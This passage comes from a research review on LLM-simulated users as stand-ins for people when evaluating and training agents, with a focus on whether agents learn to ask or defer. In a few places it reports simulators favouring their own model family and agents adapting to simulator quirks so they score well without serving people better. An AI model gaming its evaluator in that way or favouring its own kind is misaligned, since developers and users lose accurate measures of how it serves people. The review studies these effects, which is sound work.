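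The noise also affects another finding. When the researchers told the simulator to limit its politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which they take as a sign that simulation is sensitive to the prompt. On the assumptions above, 10 or 11 tasks would have moved if they had rerun the simulator without changing the prompt. They could have avoided both problems by sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and measuring the simulator with a fresh set.

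### What survives the critique

The dialect gap does not depend on the sorting, because both groups of Americans did the same tasks with the same agent. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the other group's odds of success. The gap was widest among people over 55, where Standard American English speakers succeeded 52.1% of the time and the other group 33.4%, although the other group had only 22 people of that age. Recruitment paired dialect with race, so the groups may also differ in other ways.

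A simulator that scores 50% therefore nearly matches the level for one group of Americans and overstates it by about 11 points for the other, so no correction to the simulator's average could fix both. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent, so their study doesn't show whether a ranking of agents would also differ between the groups.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty:

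| Who caused the failure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The customer alone | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The agent alone | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer and agent together | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The samples are small and the researchers assigned the blame themselves, but the difference matters for deference. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would mostly find agents making mistakes with the database, and would see fewer of the misunderstandings and half-followed instructions that were more common with people. An agent might have caught those by checking what the customer meant.

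In a much larger study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they read the scenario directly, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Simulations in which other language models played the patients overestimated how well people did, and their results correlated only weakly with people's.

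Part of the problem was missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed, and in 9 of those the person never provided it. The models in the study are old, and a current one might ask for the missing details. However, a developer would not see the need for those questions if the simulated patients described their symptoms more fully than people do.

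### Rankings in SimulatorArena

The main evidence on rankings comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to get help with a maths problem or to write a document, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the conversations.

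The simulator had either a plain prompt, which asked it to reason before each message, or a profile of the person it was imitating. To compare the two sets of ratings, the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Their headline figures, 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents, come from 27 groups (nine assistants, each at three levels of difficulty or with three types of document). The order of the nine assistants themselves is closer to what a developer wants to know:

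| | Tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 groups, plain prompt | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 27 groups, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants, plain prompt | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Nine assistants, best profile | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Pairs in the right order, plain prompt | 34 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| Pairs in the right order, best profile | 31 of 36 | 23 of 36 |

In tutoring, even the plain simulator ranked the assistants almost exactly as people did. In document writing, neither simulator did much better than guessing, which would put 18 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order, probably because people rated most of the assistants about the same. Seven of the nine received average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, with 51 conversations each. When two people worked on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. A second group of people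 might well have ranked those seven differently.

Close ratings are only part of the explanation. People's ratings of the finished documents were almost as close together, yet there the profile simulator reached 0.90 and the plain one 0.57. Some of the 0.90 may be luck, since there were ten versions of the simulator to choose from. But on τ-bench, too, simulated users matched people better on the result than on the experience of getting it, and whether an agent asks too much is part of that experience.

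Another doubt concerns the profiles, which GPT-4o wrote from the real conversations. They described how each person gave feedback and expressed emotion. If a bad tutor had made someone curt, the simulated version would be curt with that tutor too, which would help the simulator rank the tutor low. This can't explain the good result in tutoring, because the plain prompt contained no such information and did at least as well, but it may explain some of the improvement across the 27 groups.

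### Other tests with several agents

*EIBench* (2026) compares 15 models on handling emotional conversations, such as comforting someone who has lost a job or refusing a late refund. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each played the users. Separately, 42 people played the same users, talked to two unnamed models side by side and chose the better one, 4,416 times in all. Some of the ranks were:

| Model | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | People |
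|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator greatly favoured its own model. Excluding those cases, Qwen3-Max's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, and DeepSeek's had 0.70. Both simulators placed the weakest models last, as people did, but someone using them to choose the best model would have picked Claude, while people preferred Gemini. The simulators also agreed with each other (0.93) more than with people. Zerhoudi found the same pattern of shared error in simulated opinion surveys, so checking one simulator against the other would have given false reassurance. Some of the disagreement with people may come from the scoring, since people compared two models directly and the simulators scored one at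 a time.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately created favouritism by telling a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise it more warmly. Three published methods for checking simulators failed to detect this bias. They mostly score whether messages look human and fit the user's goal, and a biased user's messages can do both. Choosing a simulated user from a different model family than any of the agents is an easy precaution, but it addresses only one source of bias.

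The same study scored six simulators on how well their rankings of nine agents matched real users' reactions. MIMESIS, which was trained on users' own explanations, scored lowest, with 27 out of 100. A GPT-5-mini simulator that uses the design from SimulatorArena scored highest, with 57. MIMESIS was at a disadvantage because it received only the agent's messages, while the researchers' own simulators could also inspect the files. Still, training on human records was not enough by itself to make a simulator's rankings match users' reactions well.

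Research on search engines also suggests that only some kinds of resemblance matter. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), a classifier's measure of how human a simulator looked had almost no correlation with how well the simulator ranked search systems across two collections (0.09), though the correlation was 0.51 in one of them. A simulator's match with how far down the results people click was a better predictor in both. The study checked these rankings against experts' relevance judgements instead of live users.

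Whether a conclusion holds seems to depend as much on the agents being compared as on the simulator. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) compared a language-model simulator with real users of systems that recommend things through conversation. The simulator generally ranked systems with the same underlying architecture in the same order as users' satisfaction did, but it struggled with a more varied set. This is the expected result if a simulator's biases cancel when they affect both systems equally, because similar systems probably rely on the same habits of the user. Comparing two versions of one agent should therefore be safer than comparing two agents built differently.

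None of these studies ranks agents by how well they defer. The agents in a deference experiment differ in what they require of the user, so the good result for tutors may not hold for them.

### Directions

*HAS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do better with a user taking part than on their own. The experimenters reran 60 tasks with different simulated users, keeping the agent and judge the same. The scores changed, but agents did better with a user taking part for every simulator tried. The check included no people, so it cannot rule out an error common to all the simulators, such as answering too willingly.

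In the planning sessions, which did include people, withholding facts made more first plans unusable with both simulated users and people. But the default simulator overstated the increase, which was about 46 percentage points with the simulator and 27 with people.

The direction of some effects cannot be tested without people. Bean and colleagues had a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who consulted a language model. An experimenter using simulated patients would have to simulate how people search the internet and what they already know about illness, as well as how they talk to a chatbot, to find this result.

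### How small a human sample can check a ranking

Checking an order takes fewer people than measuring each agent's level precisely. If two agents have true success rates of *p*A and *p*B with people, and each has *n* independent conversations, the standard error of the gap between them is

√((*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)) ÷ *n*)

The table shows how often the better agent would rank first in a sample. The last column gives the number of conversations per agent needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

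| True success rates | Right order with 50 each | Right order with 150 each | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 98% | Over 99% | 90 |
| 60% and 70% | 85% | 97% | 350 |
| 60% and 65% | 70% | 81% | 1,470 |

Fifty conversations with people per agent are thus enough to detect that a simulator has reversed a large gap between two agents, but not to tell which of two similar agents scores higher. Human conversations cost Dou and colleagues $5.33 to $6.50 each, so checking two agents would cost under $700.

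An experimenter can use fewer conversations by choosing tasks on which the agents behave differently. Suppose two agents behave identically on 60% of tasks and differ on the rest because one asks and the other acts. A gap of 10 points in overall success rate then becomes 25 points on the tasks where they differ. If the success rates on those tasks are 50% and 75%, about 55 conversations per agent give the same chance of a significant result as 350 on randomly chosen tasks. The experimenter should base the choice on what the agents did in simulation, not on whether they succeeded, because selecting on success would reintroduce the drift described in *Lost in Simulation*. The sample should also include a few of the other tasks, in case the agents behave alike with the simulator but differently with people.

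Using simulated results to adjust a small human sample for easy and hard cases would help less. The benefit depends on how well simulated results predict human results in individual conversations. In SimulatorArena, the correlation between the two was 0.36 for the best tutoring profile. At that level, the adjustment would remove about 13% of the variance (0.36²), so the experiment would need roughly one-eighth fewer human conversations.

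The choice of participants may matter more than these refinements. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, they would have found a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 50% with the simulator, and could reasonably have concluded that the simulator estimated the success rate accurately.

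## Whether agents trained on simulated users serve people better

Developers also train agents with simulated users, and errors in the simulator can do more damage in training than in testing because training changes how the agent behaves. The agent tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well with the simulator, whether or not they would please a person.

Suppose an agent could pick up any of 100 habits, such as asking for everything in one broad question, and none of them would make any difference to people. The simulator's score for each habit has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error averages zero when an experimenter measures one habit, but if training keeps the habit that scores best, its score will be about 12.5 points too high on average. The agent will then seem much better in simulation even though it serves people no better.

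The argument that a simulator's oddities affect every agent equally is therefore weaker here, because only the trained agent has adapted to them. The agents that learned to ask their overly cooperative simulator almost only open-ended questions had adapted in this way.

### An assistant that learns to predict its simulator

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) made this kind of learning explicit. Their assistant, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, can ask a question, draft an answer or submit its last draft. Before it shows a draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if that reply expresses dissatisfaction, it revises the draft up to three times. Training brings these predictions closer to what the simulated user, a larger Qwen model, would write. The software uses phrases the researchers collected from more than 58,000 of the simulator's replies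 to decide whether a predicted reply expresses dissatisfaction.

With the simulated user, the assistant solved 79.6% of competition maths problems, compared with 74.1% for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But it nearly stopped asking questions on two of the three kinds of task. After training, questions made up 0% of its choices in maths, 2.9% in programming and 32.7% in document writing. Zeng and colleagues explain that a maths problem is complete as stated, while a writing request leaves most of the document unspecified. When they rewarded the assistant for varying its choices, it kept asking questions, but its scores fell.

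Asking fewer questions was evidently right for this simulated user, but whether it would be right for people depends on how they respond to a flawed draft. The reward deducted at most 0.01, from a task score between 0 and 1, for all the user's effort in a conversation, so making the user correct a draft barely lowered the reward. An assistant that has stopped asking needs the user's corrections to supply the missing fact, and people in Tang and colleagues' planning sessions often left such facts out. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

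### Earlier methods

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to question a second model, which played a user with a hidden persona. A third model, which could see the persona, wrote a good answer to each of the user's requests. The researchers kept the questions that made this answer more probable, trained the questioner on them and repeated the process. After two rounds, the questioner's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Language models both played the users and judged the answers, so the result shows that the method works in simulation, but not whether people would benefit.

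*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, so a question could score well if it led to a better document several turns later. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time. Training with a role-playing simulator can therefore make an assistant work better with people. But the study did not vary the simulator, so we can't tell from it whether a more realistic one would have helped more.

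### The same assistant trained with different users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in the same way but with different simulated users. The main simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was prompted to play a user, and another was trained further on WildChat, as UserLM was.

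In each training conversation, the hidden goal was a short summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted. The conversation lasted up to five turns. Two other language models, which also saw the summary, scored the result from 0 to 10. The training method compared five conversations from the same starting point and reinforced what the assistant had done in the better ones. A full run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

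The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered questions about it beforehand, so they would have something definite in mind. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

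| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first-named | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing user greatly raised its scores with that user but made no detectable difference to people. Participants often found this assistant's responses thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They described responses from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and more aware of context, though some found them too long.

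The result for the role-playing user is hard to reconcile with *CollabLLM*, because Suh and colleagues took their role-playing prompt from that work. One possible reason for the difference is that CollabLLM's training included document writing, the task in its human study, while the Berkeley assistants trained on general chat. The two methods also rewarded replies differently. The Berkeley result is therefore good evidence that training with a role-playing user can fail to help people, but not that it always fails.

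The two simulators also differed in how their conversations began. The role-playing user invented its opening message, while the fine-tuned user always began with a real person's message and wrote only the later ones. The 57.3% therefore reflects both the change of simulator and the change in opening messages. Each assistant also came from a single training run, and the intervals do not account for variation between runs.

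### Personas and larger simulators

To test more simulators than they could with people, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that played no part in training. The assistant writes the next reply, and three language models vote on whether it meets each item on a checklist written for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
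|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing, invented opening | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same with a newer model, 32 billion parameters | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% | 75.0% |

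The personas told the simulated user to be impatient, type carelessly or wander off the subject. Most of the improvement, though, came from the real opening messages. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of direct comparisons against the one trained with real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. Suh and colleagues conclude that trying to make role-playing users more realistic helps but does not close the gap.

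Using a newer and larger model to role-play the user made no reliable difference either. A larger fine-tuned user model did help, and the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version had a 56.8% win rate against the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human messages.

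WildBench ranked the three assistants from the human study in an order consistent with people's choices, but with larger gaps. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user had a 68.4% win rate against the untrained one on WildBench, compared with 58.1% among people. The human study used writing tasks, so even the 58.1% may be higher than it would be for other kinds of work. On WildBench, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned user rather than the role-playing one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in maths or programming. Booking an appointment may be more like maths or programming because it usually has a right answer, although what the user wants matters more than it does in a maths problem.

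The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, using scores for its single replies to real conversations. It met 61.0% of the checklist items, about the same as the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned user and more than any assistant trained with a role-playing user of that size. So training with a poor simulator can be worse than training without one. However, WildBench favours the simulator-free method because the benchmark also tests single replies.

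Scoring single replies is also a bad way to teach deference, because a clarifying question answers nothing by itself and its benefit comes later. Suh and colleagues note a similar problem with short simulated conversations, which give the simulator less time to go wrong but may end before a question has helped.

### Changing the simulator after training

An experimenter can check for some of these problems before involving people by pairing the trained assistant with a simulated user it has never met. In the Berkeley experiment, the training judges scored the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

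| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, invented opening | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, but the one trained on role-play falls about 10 points behind when tested with either fine-tuned user. In a similar comparison, where one assistant was trained with a role-playing user given real openings, the gap between the two assistants widened as the conversation with the fine-tuned user went on. An experimenter who tested each assistant only with the simulated user it was trained on would have missed these differences.

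Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it about how well an agent will serve people. Training with the role-playing user raised the score by 20 points with that user and by 12 with the fine-tuned ones, but people saw no improvement. Some of the 12-point gain may come from learning what the judges score highly, since the same two judges scored both the training and this test. The agents trained with MIMESIS also did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users, but there are no results with people, so they may not serve people better either. The check would be stronger with new judges as well as new users.

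### Personas evolved from real conversations

*CollabLLM* and the Berkeley study both concern assistants that write. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) concerns agents that act, using a later version of the τ-bench shop and airline tasks. The simulated user keeps its goal but receives an extra page of instructions on how to behave. The researchers let an automatic search write the program that produces these instructions:

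1. The program gives a language model a task and a list of traits, each of which can be on or off. The starting traits are terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. The model invents up to ten people with different combinations.
2. A second step expands each person into detailed instructions for the simulated user.
3. The simulated users talk to an agent, and the software reduces each one's messages to 19 numbers, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back.
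4. The program gets a score, and another language model reads the best and worst conversations and rewrites the program. The search repeats this up to 70 times.

The score combines two measures:

score = λ × human-likeness + (1 − λ) × coverage

A classifier trained on Zhou and colleagues' human τ-bench conversations and on ordinary simulated ones scores human-likeness as the probability that the conversation is human. Coverage is high when every real customer is close to a simulated one, and every simulated customer is close to a real one, in the space of 19 numbers. Without the coverage term, the search could converge on a single convincing persona. The weight on coverage grows as the number of personas rises from five to ten.

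The search replaced general moods with specific habits, such as sending a thought in three fragments or answering only the agent's last question. One persona types on a cracked phone on a crowded train and gives his details one at a time. In a blind test, 16 annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

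These users are convincing, but much of that may be due to their style. In the one classifier that the researchers describe in detail, three measures of message length and its variation account for about two-thirds of the weight. Some of the instructions also look more like obstruction than like behavior observed in the records. One evolved program includes an instruction for users with a certain trait to withhold at least half of what the agent asks for. Another persona, whose conversation scored 0.975 for human-likeness, is instructed to "forget" one of the two features he wants in a replacement jacket. A simulated user can therefore seem human while leaving out part of the goal, which is the most serious fault in a deference experiment.

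The researchers then trained two copies of the open model Gemma-4-31B to imitate successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the standard simulated user, and the other from a mixture that included the evolved personas. Both copies received the same amount of data and training. Using only successful conversations should have removed many in which the simulated user never stated its goal. Imitation also gives an agent less opportunity to exploit a simulator than trial and error does.

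### The live study

Thirty-six people then played customers in 239 chats with the two agents, covering 30 tasks. Neither they nor the researchers running the study knew which agent was which.

| | Trained with standard users only | Trained with personas added |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, by the benchmark's check | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Participant rated the chat easy | 39.7% | 43.5% |
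| Participant reported unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Searches and changes per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes the first row as a 23% improvement, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The evidence for a drop in unwanted actions is stronger, though still just short of the usual standard for significance. The evidence for both results is weaker than these calculations imply, because each person took part in several chats. After adjusting for the task, the researchers found that the odds of success doubled, whereas in the raw figures they were about 1.4 times as high. The adjusted figure is probably unstable, because each agent had only about four chats on each task.

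The last two rows suggest that the agent trained with personas talked more before it acted. It may have learned to check with the customer, which would be desirable. But the other agent's number of searches and changes varied much more between chats (a standard deviation of 19.6, against 3.9), so a few chats in which it repeated itself many times could account for much of the difference.

The study's design may also have helped the agent trained with personas. The software showed participants cue cards during the chat to stop them from reciting their whole task at the start. Each set suggested one cooperative response and one resistant one, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. Participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the cards, but the suggestions came from a language model and closely resembled the behaviour of the evolved personas. People without cue cards might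 have resisted less often.

Tests with simulated users only partly predicted these results. When the researchers trained on both domains together, the two agents tied at 65.0% with the standard simulated user, so that test gave no reason to prefer either. With four deliberately difficult simulated users, the agent trained with personas led 34.1% to 31.7%, both close to the success rates with people. The live study used a different selection of tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

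### A building assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* is the closest of these studies to a full assistance game. Its assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan. The shared reward is one point for each correct change to a block and minus one for each wrong change. If only the next block matters, the assistant should build when it is more than 50% sure the change is correct and otherwise wait. It defers by waiting because it cannot ask questions in words.

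The assistant's network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. It uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as a chess program does. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player who would behave like a person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. They then compared several ways of building a simulated player:

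| Simulated player | How badly it predicted people's moves | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to finish the house | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The middle column is the cross-entropy, which is higher when people make moves to which the model gave a low probability. The player trained only to finish was far too efficient and predicted people badly. The pure imitator predicted individual moves best, but its small mistakes added up and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose a player that plans ahead while staying close to the imitator's behavior. It predicts people almost as well as the imitator does and works at nearly their pace.

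Including an assistant in half of the recordings probably helps, because modelling the human as working alone misled the robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's toy-block example.

With the simulated player, the trained assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested it with people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the trained assistant, with an assistant trained only to imitate recordings, and with a human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were also impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

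This is the clearest case of a benefit carrying over from a simulated user to people, and it took only 18 recorded sessions. But people tried only one assistant trained in this way, so the results don't show that the human recordings made the difference; an assistant trained with the over-efficient player might have helped them too. In an older experiment with the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained with a model of human play cooperated better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves.

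Users are also easier to simulate in Minecraft than in conversation. By breaking a wrong block, the user shows the assistant which block is wrong, so a correction always contains some of the missing information. In conversation, a person can say no without indicating what is wrong.

### Which results concern deference

Most of these studies measured whether people liked an assistant or succeeded with it, which may have little to do with whether it asked at the right moments.

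| | Users in the main test | Main measures | Bearing on deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Language models | Preference for the final answer | Trained to ask, judged on the answer |
| CollabLLM | 201 people | Satisfaction and time spent | Indirect |
| Suh and colleagues | 283 people | Choice between two replies | None directly |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | 36 people | Task success and ratings | Reports of unwanted actions |
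| Laidlaw and colleagues | People | Building actions and helpfulness | Waiting and correction, partly from comments |
| Zeng and colleagues | Language models | Task score and user effort | Counted how often the assistant asked |

The main results from people don't distinguish questions the agent needed to ask from questions that only took up time. People could choose an assistant 58% of the time because its prose is warmer. Even a fall in unwanted actions is ambiguous, because an agent that takes fewer actions overall will also take fewer unwanted ones.

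### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would combine the Berkeley design with tasks that require deference. Researchers would train copies of one agent either with a standard role-playing user, with a simulated user built from human records, or on real conversations without a simulator. The simulated conversations should all begin with the same real messages, and each method needs at least three training runs so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. REVOIR would be a useful extra comparison because it decides when to ask without having been trained on a simulated user.

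People who had no part in building the simulators would then use every agent, including the untrained one. They would be given written goals and have some of their pay at stake, but they would get no cards suggesting how to react. Some tasks should require the agent to ask a question and others should not, and some should include a step that requires permission. The researchers would count missed questions, unnecessary questions and steps taken without permission, and record what each agent did after a user refused without giving a reason.

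To have an 80% chance of confirming the live study's fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, experimenters would need about 270 chats per agent, more than twice as many as the study had. Confirming the rise in task success would take about 720 per agent. At ten chats an hour and the Berkeley study's pay of $15 an hour, 270 chats with each of two agents would cost about $800 in wages.

If the agent trained with the role-playing user deferred as well when working with people as the agent trained on human records, developers could keep using the simpler simulator. If only the agent trained on human records beat the untrained one, the records would be worth collecting. If neither did, people would have to take part in the training itself.
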